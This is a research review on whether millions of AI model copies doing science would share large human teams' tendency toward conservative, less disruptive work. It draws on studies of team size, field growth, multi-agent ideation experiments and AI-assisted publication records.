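Citation records describe people, who have careers to protect, limited time to read and different educations. AI copies, many instances of one trained model running at the same time, would have none of these in the same form. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, again imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work separately on unrelated tasks or together as human colleagues do, and some groups of them might get extra training for particular jobs.

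Some writers expect collectives of AI copies to share the weaknesses of large human teams, others expect them to avoid those weaknesses, and others doubt that evidence about people can settle the question.

### The view that the pattern carries over

A million copies working on one coordinated programme would be by far the largest research team in history. If the 2019 finding on team size holds for them, they would mostly develop ideas that are already popular, and each extra copy would add labour without adding a different background. Several of the writers discussed here defend parts of this view, though none defends all of it. For example, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* that big groups, whether of people or of language models, often settle on a single answer, which leaves them too little variety to explore alternatives.

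Training may lead models to favor established ideas, because predicting existing scientific text rewards agreement with what scientists have already written. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a model that reproduced the literature perfectly would preserve current knowledge but might never produce a scientific revolution.

The best evidence that AI systems think alike comes from Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*. They gave the same task to 25 language models, 13 senior researchers and 60 doctoral students. Each participant predicted which features of academic papers are associated with a discussion of racial or gender inequality, and wrote a theory to explain the pattern. The researchers compared the predictions with the patterns a machine-learning analysis had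 found.

Individually, the models predicted about as well as the people on two of the four tasks and better on the other two. But people gained more from pooling their predictions. On one task the combined human prediction was clearly more accurate than the combined AI prediction (0.584 against 0.475, where 1 is a perfect match), and the human predictions were on average 86% more diverse. The gap in diversity was even larger for the written theories, with a clustering program assigning 92–100% of the models' theories to a dense core of similar texts, compared with 9.6–31.5% of the people's.

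The study used 25 different models, so copies of a single model would presumably be even more alike. But it covers only one topic in social science. On one of the harder tasks, the pooled AI predictions were ahead, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### The argument that insight is serial

Jacky Liang goes furthest in arguing that extra copies add labour but not insight. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, which replies directly to Amodei, Liang (2026) treats a task as a series of E decisions. For a fraction ν of them, the AI agent cannot predict what its human user wants, so the user has to decide. The user also has to check the agent's work, correct it and divide up the task. Total human effort is then

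H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up. Better agents make all these terms smaller, but a task twice as long still needs twice as much human effort. Liang admits that this is essentially bookkeeping, because the assumptions already make every cost proportional to E.

He then considers teams of people who each use AI agents. A larger team splits the work among more people but spends more time coordinating, and the agents add to that burden because everyone produces more output for the others to integrate. The team size that finishes soonest is

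n* = √(cE / (β + γτ))

where c is the human work per decision, β is the cost of coordinating with each extra person, τ is how many times faster the agents make each person, and γ is the cost of integrating the output. For a task of 5,000 decisions, the best team shrinks from 100 people without AI to about 18 with agents that multiply output by ten. Liang chose the values behind these numbers and did not estimate them from data.

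Those are teams of people, so the formula does not show how many copies should work together. For copies, Liang argues separately that insight is serial, meaning that each breakthrough depends on understanding the last one, so running more instances does not produce the next one sooner. He applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that describes how much parallel work can speed up a job that has a serial part. If 90% of research is routine work that copies can share and 10% is serial insight, a thousand copies would speed it up 9.9 times and a million copies just under 10 times. He concludes that a country of geniuses would work best as a small team of thinkers directing a huge workforce to carry out their plans.

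A weakness in Liang's argument is that he defines novelty as what the agent cannot guess about its user's wishes, rather than what is new to science. If a mathematician wants only a proof of a stated theorem, the agent can easily understand the request, but the proof could still be entirely new. Liang's prediction that AI would be "mediocre at pushing the frontier" has also dated quickly, since AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, though he did allow for an exception where a computer can verify the result.

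The claim about serial insight also leaves out search. Even if each insight depends on the one before, many copies could look for the next one at the same time, and the first to find it could tell the others. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) cites the COVID-19 vaccines, CRISPR gene editing and the structure of DNA as cases where several groups tried different routes at once when nobody knew which would work. Liang's serial part may therefore be real but shorter when more groups search, provided they do not all search in the same place.

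### The view that copies escape the pattern

The opposite view is that large human teams are cautious for reasons that do not apply to software. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* supports both views. It supports this one by listing fatigue, reputation, disciplinary identity and attachment to a career-long theory among the constraints that AI systems lack.

Li and colleagues found some support for the last item. After seeing the actual patterns, the models changed their written theories 42% more than the people did. But the models' revisions had no clear relationship with how wrong their predictions had been, while people revised more when their predictions had been further from the evidence. The revised AI theories were also as similar to one another as the originals.

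Copies may also need large teams less. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that a company could give its AI workers the equivalent of PhDs in every relevant field, because it would spread the cost of training over thousands of copies. A small team that works well could then be copied and put to work on a thousand projects at once.

An operator could likewise run a million copies as 333,333 teams of three, each with its own project, and so get the benefits of small teams. Tests on AI agents by Wang, Chen and colleagues give some support for splitting copies up, since ten teams of ten outperformed one team of 100.

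Operators may choose not to split up AI copies, even if they can. Patel also imagines a company in which copies of one AI chief executive write every product strategy and review every piece of code, with "everything flowing from a single coherent vision". This would be an extremely hierarchical team, and Xu, Wu and Evans found that hierarchical human teams produce less novel work. A company that cares most about efficiency might still prefer this structure. Patel gives only a 25% chance that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

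### The view that human data cannot say

James Evans, who co-wrote the 2019 study, thinks research on human groups should guide the design of AI collectives. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect an agent facing a hard problem to start new copies of itself, give them different parts of the problem and recombine the results. They write that social scientists have spent a century studying team size, composition and hierarchy, and that almost none of this research has been applied to AI reasoning. They do not recommend a team size, and on that topic they cite an older paper on the growth of teams, not the 2019 finding that small teams produce more disruptive work.

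The network scientist Petter Holme replied to them in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026). He points out that groups also have mechanisms that make them collectively stupid, and that nobody knows whether these would outweigh collective intelligence in groups of agents. He thinks researchers should "stop building arguments on analogies to human society", partly because developers may soon optimise AI systems in ways that make them less like people.

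Holme's caution is reasonable, since there is no record of a million AI copies doing science. But the analogy with human teams combines several explanations, and some are more likely than others to apply to copies.

### Which causes would survive copying

None of the writers above discusses the proposed causes of caution in large human teams one by one, so the answers in this table are inferences from the evidence that follows.

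| Proposed cause in human teams | Would it affect copies of one model? |
|---|---|
| Risk aversion | Not through careers, but agents can become cautious as they work |
| Funding pressure | Yes, if whoever pays for the computing rewards quick results |
| Coordination cost | Probably much less than for people |
| Conformity | Probably more than for people |
| Attention to recent, popular work | Unknown |
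| Specialisation | Only if developers create specialists on purpose |

**Risk aversion.** Copies have no reputation to lose, but they can still become risk-averse. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had agents improve a computer program over many rounds. At first, each proposal changed around 100 lines of code. After a single agent had used four dollars' worth of computing, it was changing only a few. The researchers then wiped the agents' memory and restarted them from the best solution so far, and 32 of 36 restarts led to a new best solution within the next round. The agents' caution came from a long history of earlier attempts, which an operator can delete for an AI but not for a human researcher.

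AI copies do not write grant proposals, but they could still face funding pressure because somebody pays for the computers they run on. Patel suggests that a firm might give more computing power to the departments that perform best. If it judged performance after a few months, it would cut off projects that need ten years to show results, much as human funders may do.

**Coordination.** Patel expects copies to exchange information with almost no miscommunication, and Singer and Garzino Demo argue that AI groups avoid the personal friction that makes diverse human teams hard to run. Today's agents still have some difficulty coordinating, since the single teams that Wang, Chen and colleagues tested did worse with 100 members than with 64. Easier communication could also make the copies less original. Reviewing earlier work, Tan and colleagues say that communication spreads good ideas among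 agents but makes their proposals more alike as soon as they read one another's full solutions.

**Conformity.** Tan and colleagues also cite studies in which debating agents adopted an incorrect majority view, and in which discussion led groups to compromises that held back their best member. Copies also share blind spots. Singer and Garzino Demo point out that a model criticising its own work generally has the same gaps in its knowledge as when it did the work. Even a thousand copies asked for a second opinion may therefore repeat the first.

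Small human teams cite older and less popular papers than large ones do. A model may have been trained on far more old papers than any person has read, but popular ideas appear more often in its training text, so it may be more likely to produce them. None of the studies here measures this. If models do favor popular ideas, an operator could easily counter the tendency by giving each team a different set of neglected papers to start from.

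The burden of knowledge may not apply to copies that already know every field. But specialisation also makes people different from one another without anyone planning it, and copies don't get this variety automatically. Amodei and Patel both expect some copies to specialise, although Patel thinks they would differ mainly in skills and still share most of their factual knowledge.

Without careers and specialisation, AI copies would face less pressure towards safe work, but because they share one model, they would also lack much of the variety that human teams have. The net effect depends on how strongly each factor affects human teams, and studies of citation records have not measured that.

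### Why nobody can extend the human numbers

A tempting shortcut is to take the measured effect of one extra author and multiply it. Leibel and Bornmann's average estimate was a fall of 0.009 standard deviations in the disruption index for each added author. For a million authors, that gives

1,000,000 × (−0.009) = −9,000 standard deviations

This is impossible because the index cannot go below −1, which is only about 71 standard deviations below the average in their data. A straight line with this slope would reach −1 at about 8,000 authors. The critics' model, which rises by 0.006 standard deviations per author, gives an equally impossible gain of 6,000 standard deviations for a million authors.

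Extrapolating to very large teams depends on the shape of the curve. Leibel and Bornmann's straight line gives a gap of 0.045 standard deviations between teams of two and teams of seven. A curve in which each doubling of team size lowers the score by the same amount could produce the same gap, but at a million authors it would give a fall of only about half a standard deviation. No paper in their sample had more than 15 authors, so the data offer almost no way to choose between these curves, even though their predicted falls at a million authors differ by a factor of nearly 20,000.

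A better curve relating team size to disruption would still describe human teams, not groups of AI copies. Each added author in the data brings a different education and different unfinished ideas, which an added copy lacks unless someone supplies them.

### Field size as a closer comparison

A million AI copies would probably write a very large number of papers rather than one paper with a million authors. None of the writers above compares these copies to a growing research field, but the comparison requires much less extrapolation than extending the team-size findings to a team of a million, because some fields have already grown from 1,000 papers a year to 100,000.

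Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, studied this growth using 90.6 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and 1.8 billion citations among them. They treated the Web of Science's 241 subjects as fields and compared years when a field published few papers with years when it published many. They expected large numbers of new papers to entrench the old ones, for two reasons. Overloaded readers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, which pushes authors to attach their ideas to famous papers. New ideas also interfere with one another when they arrive too fast. Chu and Evans compare this to a pile of sand. If grains fall slowly, one can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, many small slides collide and none spreads far.

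The disruption index fell steeply as fields grew. The figures below come from curves that Chu and Evans fitted to the data.

| Papers published in the field that year | Share scoring above zero | Share scoring in the top 5% of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% |

Other measures pointed the same way. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published 100,000. Across all fields, the ranking of the 50 most cited papers also became more stable, and its correlation with the next year's ranking rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000. Papers that reached the most cited 0.1% typically took nine years to do so in the smaller fields and less than one year in the largest,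 which suggests that few papers in the largest fields rose gradually as readers discovered them.

The most obvious objection is that fields grow as they age, and an older field may have settled on its best ideas. Chu and Evans address this in the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. With the calendar year held constant, ten times as many papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. In electrical and electronic engineering, the largest field, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 1% when the field was ten times larger. These checks make field age a weaker explanation, but Chu and Evans say they cannot rule it out directly.

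Part of the stability may also come from larger citation counts, which vary proportionally less by chance. In a small field, a leading paper might receive five citations a year, and chance alone could easily make that three or seven, enough to change the ranking. In a huge field, a leading paper might receive 500, and chance would change that by only about 4%, so the ranking would be steadier even if readers behaved the same way in both fields.

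The two results on disruption are open to the same criticisms as the 2019 study, because Chu and Evans used disruption scores that Lingfei Wu supplied. Large fields are mostly recent, and recent papers have long reference lists, which may distort their scores. The results on citation shares and rankings do not use the disruption index, so they are better evidence.

A stable list of famous papers also does not prove that a field has stalled. A 1976 article on a method for measuring protein has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans concede that the field has hardly been stagnant. Progress might also happen within specialities too small for their 241 categories to show. The *Physics Today* editorial *It's all too much* (2021) called their hypothesis plausible. According to a blog post on the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science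 (PNAS)* (2021), tools that a small laboratory can easily test may still spread quickly in large fields, as CRISPR and deep learning did.

Copies could greatly increase the number of papers. If 333,333 teams each wrote one paper a month, they would produce about 11,000 papers a day, or 4 million a year, which is 40 times as many as the largest fields in the study. A copy that read one paper a minute without stopping would finish 1,440 a day. Copies would therefore have to choose what to read, as people do, but nobody knows whether they would also fall back on famous papers.

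Copies that shared every result at once might avoid the collisions in the sandpile, but they would risk settling on an answer too early. Singer and Garzino Demo give the example of stomach ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers turned to stomach acid. A few kept working on the bacterial explanation, and in the 1980s they turned out to be right. If every researcher had immediately accepted the 1954 result, nobody would have continued that work.

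The operator of an AI collective could tell the copies to write fewer papers, an option that human science lacks. Chu and Evans doubt that scientists could agree to publish less, because anyone who did would damage their own career and those of their students, whereas copies have no such careers.

### What varies between copies

The case for running many small teams of copies depends on how much their attempts differ. Suppose that one unusual idea would open a new field, and that each of the 333,333 teams has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it. If the teams succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

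1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^333,333 ≈ 0.03%

Now suppose the operator gives each team different starting material, such as old papers, unfamiliar data or a problem from a distant field. If this raises each team's chance to one in 100,000, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%. The probabilities are invented, but both cases have the same model and number of teams and differ only in the starting material.

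Only some of the teams need the improvement. If 3,333 of them had a one-in-1,000 chance and the rest had none, the chance that at least one team succeeds would still be 96%. An operator could therefore leave most copies on ordinary work and have 1% of them search in unlikely places.

Whether the teams' attempts are independent matters as much as each team's chance of success. The teams might follow only 1,000 distinct approaches, with all the teams that share an approach succeeding or failing together. If each approach then has a one in 100,000 chance of finding the idea, the overall chance is about 1%, and the other 332,333 teams do not increase it.

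A formula from Wang, Chen and colleagues makes a related point about quality. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score among N independent attempts is approximately

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

Under this formula, going from 1,000 teams to 333,333 raises the best result by only about 1.3 standard deviations. Doubling the spread of scores among the original 1,000 teams would raise it by more than three. Extreme breakthroughs may be more common than a bell curve predicts, in which case extra attempts would raise the best result further.

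Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to make AI agents differ. An operator can increase the randomness in how a model chooses its words, give agents different instructions or perspectives, or use models with different training data or designs. They think the third method produces the deepest differences, because such models are less likely to make the same mistakes. Copies of a single model can use only the first two methods, and neither adds knowledge that the model never learned. New experimental results or documents from outside its training data could, which is a reason to give copies different material as well as different instructions.

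*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that adding agents brings diminishing returns, and that only differences among correct lines of reasoning reliably improve results. The study covers agents that vote or debate, so its findings may not apply to open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance which line of reasoning is correct.

Somebody must also recognise the good idea once a team has found it. If each team had a one in 100,000 chance of success, the 333,333 teams would produce about three good ideas. A checking process that wrongly approved one bad idea in 1,000 would also pass more than 300 false ones. In mathematics, a computer can remove nearly all of these by checking proofs. In medicine, each idea might need a laboratory experiment or a clinical trial, so the true ones could wait a long time to be tested.

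## Experiments that vary the size and make-up of AI agent teams

Researchers can give the same problem to AI agent teams of different sizes, a comparison that citation records don't allow. Since 2024, several groups have asked teams of language-model agents for ideas, changed one feature of the team at a time, and scored the results.

Some of these experiments rate how good or how new each idea is, while others measure how much the ideas differ from one another. A million copies of an agent that all had the same excellent idea would get the top score for quality and almost zero for variety. Several results that seem to contradict each other come from studies that measured different outcomes.

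### Whether agent teams have a best size

Su, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Many Heads Are Better Than One*, built VirSci, a simulated research community. Each agent has the anonymized profile of a real scientist, including research interests and past co-authors. One agent leads and invites others to join its team. The team agrees on a topic, searches older papers, proposes ideas, votes for the most novel one and writes an abstract for a paper based on that idea. Su and colleagues ran versions of VirSci on GPT-4o and on two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta.

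To score an abstract, they used a text model to measure its distance from real papers. They split these papers into older and newer ones at a chosen date and found the five in each group that were most like the new abstract. The score is

overall novelty = (distance from older papers × citations of newer papers) / distance from newer papers

An abstract scores high if it is unlike earlier work and close to well-cited later work. On this measure, novelty rose with team size up to eight agents and then fell. Five rounds of discussion also scored higher than fewer or more.

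Su and colleagues see this as agreeing with the 2019 finding that small teams are more disruptive, but the match is poor because disruption in human papers starts to fall with the first added author. The peak at eight agents looks more like the finding that unusual journal pairs were most common in papers with eight authors. That may be a coincidence, since an extra agent only gives the same model another profile to read.

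The formula also gives higher scores to abstracts on popular subjects. If two abstracts are equally far from older and newer papers, but the newer papers near one of them have three times as many citations, that abstract scores three times as high, although it is no more original. Experts rated 200 of the abstracts, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the formula's scores, which therefore account for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

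Other experiments found no best size. In *Beyond Brainstorming*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2025) had agents running on DeepSeek-V3 write research proposals on 20 machine-learning topics, 50 per topic in each condition. Two other language models scored the proposals from 1 to 10. After eight rounds of discussion, teams of three, four and five agents received almost identical novelty scores (8.19, 8.20 and 8.20). The length of discussion mattered more than team size, as going from five rounds to twelve raised a three-agent team's novelty score from 7.90 to 8.27 but lowered its workability score from 7.70 to 7.59.

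Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, used human raters and defined creativity as novelty times usefulness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Teams of three GPT-4.1 agents averaged 0.280 and teams of six averaged 0.271. Human teams of three and six averaged 0.155 and 0.142. For both AI and human teams, the difference between team sizes is small enough to be chance.

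*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) has the same two lead authors as *Beyond Brainstorming* and a similar set-up, with DeepSeek-V3 agents writing 1,000 proposals in each condition. It measures the variety of the proposals with the Vendi score, which estimates how many different ideas a set contains. A set of fifty proposals scores 1 if they are all identical and 50 if they are all unrelated. When experts compared sets of proposals, they agreed with the Vendi score about which was more varied in 87% of cases.

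In the main result on team size, the Vendi score per agent fell from 1.03 in teams of three to 0.47 in teams of seven. Multiplying by the number of agents gives total scores of about 3.1 and 3.3, so the range of ideas was only slightly wider in the larger teams. Each session ended in one proposal regardless of team size, so there was little reason to expect variety to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

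*Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) is more favourable to large teams. It reports that adding agents, lengthening the dialogue and varying the agents' personas (the characters their instructions tell them to play) each made the ideas more diverse.

### Agents that talk and agents that work apart

An operator with a million copies of a model would probably run many groups at once, so it matters whether agents do better when they can read each other's work. *The Weight of Teamwork* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on a task that can be scored without judging novelty. Agents saw a few rows of data and proposed a formula to explain them, and a program measured the formula's error on data the agents had not seen. Each condition allowed 50 model calls per problem. The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 100 problems.

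Ten agents with five calls each, working separately, beat one agent with all 50 calls on 86 of the 100 problems. The average gain was equivalent to cutting the error to a fifth of its value, but a few large improvements produced most of it, and the median reduction was about 22%. Each of the ten agents also started afresh, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of more agents from the benefit of starting over.

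Shi and colleagues then compared five separate agents with five agents that communicated in different ways.

| How the five agents communicated | Different formula structures per problem (median) | Average error compared with separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8.5 | – |
| Each read all the others' previous answers | 7 | No clear difference |
| Through one central agent | 5 | No clear difference |
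| Each read only the agent before it in a ring | 2 | About twice as large |

Every form of communication reduced variety, but only the ring did clearly worse than separate agents. The result also depended on how the team chose its answer. When Shi and colleagues accepted only formulas from the last round, the agents that read everyone's answers did much worse than separate agents. The communicating agents had probably found better formulas earlier and dropped them.

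These agents were weak searchers, since even ten working separately beat a formula that always predicts the average on only 38 problems. On 41 problems with the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra, the ring again had a larger average error, but the median difference was zero for every form of communication.

Keeping agents apart can reduce the variety of their ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) tested ways to get more diverse product ideas from GPT-4o. Starting a new session for each idea sharply reduced diversity, probably because each session had no access to the ideas from earlier ones. Asking an agent to make its ideas bolder also reduced diversity. People working without AI had the most diverse ideas, followed by pairs in which a person chose the problem and the AI proposed the solution.

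*Diversity Collapse* suggests a middle course. Chen and colleagues found that agents began with the most varied ideas when each wrote down its own before reading the others'. Splitting a team into subgroups kept the agents criticising one another for longer.

### Newcomers, mixed fields and seniority

Human teams tend to score higher on originality when more of their members are new to one another. In VirSci, novelty was highest when about half of a team's members had not worked together before, and lower when none of them had. The agents had no shared past of their own, only that of the real scientists whose profiles they were given. Because co-authors tend to have similar interests, the result may reflect how similar the profiles were more than the effect of new working relationships.

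Su and colleagues found a similar curve when they varied the mix of topics, with novelty peaking when 50% or 75% of the members specialised in distinct topics. They also found that larger teams benefited from more variety. This resembles the finding that human-written papers do best when they add some distant material to a familiar base.

*Beyond Brainstorming* tested mixed fields along with leadership and seniority. The scores below are the overall quality ratings given by two language model judges.

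| Team | Score from Qwen3-32B | Score from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 7.75 | 7.52 |
| Three agents, no leader | 8.21 | 7.96 |
| Three agents with a leader | 8.32 | 7.98 |
| Experts from different fields | 8.52 | 8.09 |
| Mixed seniority | 8.48 | 8.09 |
| Early-career researchers only | 7.73 | 7.56 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a leader improves the work substantially, but the gain they cite, 0.57 from the first judge, compares a team with a leader to a single agent. The gain over a team without a leader is only 0.11 from one judge and 0.02 from the other. The advantage of a team over a single agent is better supported. In 40 blind comparisons, human reviewers preferred the team's proposal 87.5% of the time.

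A year later, *Diversity Collapse* measured the variety of proposals, which reversed the order of some of these teams. Early-career teams had the highest Vendi score, at 8.08, and interdisciplinary experts the lowest, at 4.65. The interdisciplinary teams still scored higher on quality, by 8.50 to 7.88. An operator who wanted one good proposal would choose the interdisciplinary experts, but one who planned to run thousands of teams and keep the best few results might prefer the early-career teams.

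The evidence that hierarchy narrows ideas is weaker than Chen and colleagues suggest. Proposals from teams led by a senior expert clustered tightly, but so did proposals from teams with no leader or roles. When agents talked as equals, senior personas produced more varied ideas than junior ones. Chen and colleagues infer that expertise and hierarchy together cause the narrowing. That would fit the finding that human teams with flatter structures do more novel work, but the experiment doesn't show why proposals from teams without any hierarchy also clustered.

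Personas had a different effect in the creativity study, where Hu and colleagues gave some GPT-4.1 agents descriptions of real people from their human teams. Agents with different personas were no more creative overall than agents with none. Their ideas were rated less novel (0.480 against 0.541) but more useful. Realistic descriptions of ordinary participants may have led the model to produce more ordinary ideas.

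### Agent teams against human teams

The same study includes the only large comparison between agent teams and human teams. Hu and colleagues collected 341 ideas from 114 human teams and 4,541 from agent teams running on GPT-4.1, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, or a mixture of models. The six tasks included cutting plastic waste, keeping employees from leaving and stopping an imaginary disease that spreads when people say "sorry". Five trained raters scored all the ideas without knowing who had produced them.

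Agent teams averaged 0.297 for creativity and human teams 0.151, a gap of 1.5 standard deviations. Nearly all of the gap came from novelty (0.532 against 0.309), since the two groups' ideas were about equally useful. The best agent idea scored 0.77 and the best human idea 0.48, but the agent sample was 13 times as large and so more likely to include an exceptional idea. Comparing the top 5% of each group is fairer, and the agents scored higher there too.

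Teamwork explains only a small part of the agent teams' advantage over human teams. A single GPT-4.1 agent averaged 0.253, already well above the human teams, and the best arrangement of GPT-4.1 agents reached 0.298. In all three model settings tested, a single agent accounted for roughly 70–80% of the gap between human teams and the best agent teams. This figure understates the single agent's share, because Hu and colleagues chose the best team arrangement after seeing the scores.

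For GPT-4.1, scores depended on how the agents communicated. Teams that only proposed and rated ideas, without discussing them, averaged 0.212, worse than one agent alone. Teams that repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the existing ones averaged 0.308. For o3 with high reasoning effort, the arrangement made hardly any difference, with scores between 0.322 and 0.345. If this pattern continues, team design may matter less as models improve.

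The human teams had at most 12 minutes per task. About half of the participants were students, and they were not specialists in supply chains or waste. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite every idea in about 100 words to hide its style. This was sensible, but it could have removed details that made some human ideas distinctive. The result is good evidence that agents can outdo casual brainstorming, but it does not show that they can outdo a research group that has worked on a problem for years.

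### Whether varied ideas lead to better results

Variety is valuable only if it helps agents find something that works. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, using MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent earns a medal if its solution would have ranked high enough against the human entrants. The study's 11,000 runs, with six language models, took 264,000 GPU-hours.

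Each agent began with up to five draft solutions. Audran-Reiss and colleagues recorded which kind of machine-learning model each draft planned to train and measured how evenly the drafts were spread across those kinds. Agents with more varied drafts won medals more often, with a correlation of 0.57. But the data formed two clusters, one of stronger models such as o3 with varied drafts and many medals, and one of weaker models with neither, so general ability could explain both the variety and the medals.

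To test whether varied ideas cause better results, the researchers ran one model, DeepSeek-R1, on 22 of the competitions with two sets of instructions. The normal set encouraged variety, and the altered set asked for similar ideas. With the altered set, the share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% under one search method and from 47.0% to 38.6% under another.

About half of the fall came from two competitions. In both, the agents with less varied ideas kept trying to train the same model, ran out of time and sometimes submitted nothing. Agents with normal instructions occasionally made the same mistake but had other drafts to fall back on. Variety therefore helped largely because agents had alternatives when they could not carry out a plan, and that benefit should shrink as agents become better programmers.

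The experiment only reduced variety, so it does not show that more than the usual amount would help. A separate test made the model's word choice more random, and the medal rate did not change. An operator who wants copies to explore more widely may need a better method. *FML-bench* (2025) used another set of machine-learning tasks and found that, among agents running the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. When researchers changed the model inside the same agent, variety did not determine the outcome.

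These studies used a single agent exploring several options, not a team. They are still relevant to a collective of copies, because the copies' separate attempts would serve the same purpose as the five drafts.

Models may also become more alike as they improve. Chen and colleagues compared several models and found that the more heavily trained ones, such as GPT-5.1, kept to a narrow range of ideas however the team was arranged. Their comparison cannot isolate the cause, because the models differ in much more than how developers trained them to behave. *On the Effects of Reasoning Effort and Prompt-Based Diversification on Scientific Ideation* suggests the opposite. Across 300,000 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the distance between ideas by 13–36%, but ratings of originality did not change detectably.

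Some recent systems still produce conservative ideas. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared several ways of generating research ideas with AI. The AI Scientist, a system that automates whole research projects, gave the least original ideas when it ran on GPT-5.4.

### What these tests do not measure

Language models did much of the judging. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that such judges agree poorly with experts, and that ideas with high novelty ratings did not hold up when researchers carried them out. In *Diversity Collapse*, DeepSeek-V3 scored the quality of proposals that DeepSeek-V3 agents had written. *Beyond Brainstorming* checked its judges against two graduate students on 40 proposals and found an average error below 0.5 points. That is reasonable agreement, but several differences between team types are smaller than 0.5 points, so a consistent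 bias in the judges could produce them.

Distance between texts is a poor measure of novelty, because a confused abstract can also be unlike anything published. VirSci's measure has the further problem that it gives higher scores to abstracts that resemble papers from after the chosen date, and the language models may have seen some of those papers in training. Su and colleagues argue that this does not undermine their results, but a test with papers published after the models' training would be cleaner.

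The personas do not give agents real expertise. A "junior" agent is the same model prompted to act less experienced, which may be why early-career teams scored no better than one agent. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by mixing DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 in one team, and the ranking of team types stayed the same. None of these studies gave agents private data or separate training, which would be closer to how human specialists differ.

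The main comparisons also covered only teams of three to eight agents, which disbanded after a few rounds of discussion. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025. These experiments don't resemble millions of AI copies working for months and adding to a shared literature.

The main limitation of these experiments is that none tracked whether other researchers built on a team's ideas, so they can't confirm or refute the claim that small teams produce more disruptive work. A direct test would need a community of agents or people who are free to choose which teams' ideas to build on, and enough time for those choices to accumulate.

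## What science done with AI looks like so far

Scientists used AI tools for decades before anyone could run a team of agents, so the publication record already shows how papers that rely on AI differ from other papers. Most of this evidence is about AI tools that people use for one part of a project. The evidence on AI systems that produce whole results comes mainly from 2026.

### More papers per scientist, on a narrower range of topics

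*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It excludes computer science and mathematics, where researchers mostly develop AI methods instead of applying them.

A language model trained to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. On a sample of 1,320 papers labelled by experts, the model reached an F1 score of 0.875. This measure penalises both missed papers and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The method cannot detect AI use that the title and abstract don't mention, such as help from a chatbot with code or wording.

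Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Much of this gap is probably due to differences between the scientists who take up AI and those who don't. The supplement compares 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar early records and never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users published 9.61% more papers a year and received 24.45% more citations.

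To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a list of 768 numbers that represents its subject. They repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from each field, and measured how far the most distant paper in each batch lay from the batch's centre. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. A single odd paper can change this measure, but AI papers were also less evenly spread across topics.

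Hao and colleagues also looked at whether papers that cite the same earlier work cite one another. Ten such papers could have up to 45 citations among themselves. The share of possible citations that occurred was 22% lower when the earlier work had used AI. Researchers who built on the same AI-assisted paper built less on each other's work, which Hao and colleagues take as a sign that AI mostly automates established fields.

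### How scientists can gain while a field narrows

Suppose 100 researchers work on 20 topics, five on each, and AI works well on only four of the topics because those have large datasets. A researcher who moves to one of the four publishes more and gets more citations. If half of the other 80 move, the four topics will have 15 people each and the remaining 16 will have two or three each. Each move makes sense for the researcher, but most topics lose half their people.

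Hao's co-authors, including James Evans, describe a feedback loop to Zhao (2026) in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*. Popular problems lead people to build large datasets, the datasets make AI useful, and the resulting advances attract more researchers to the same problems.

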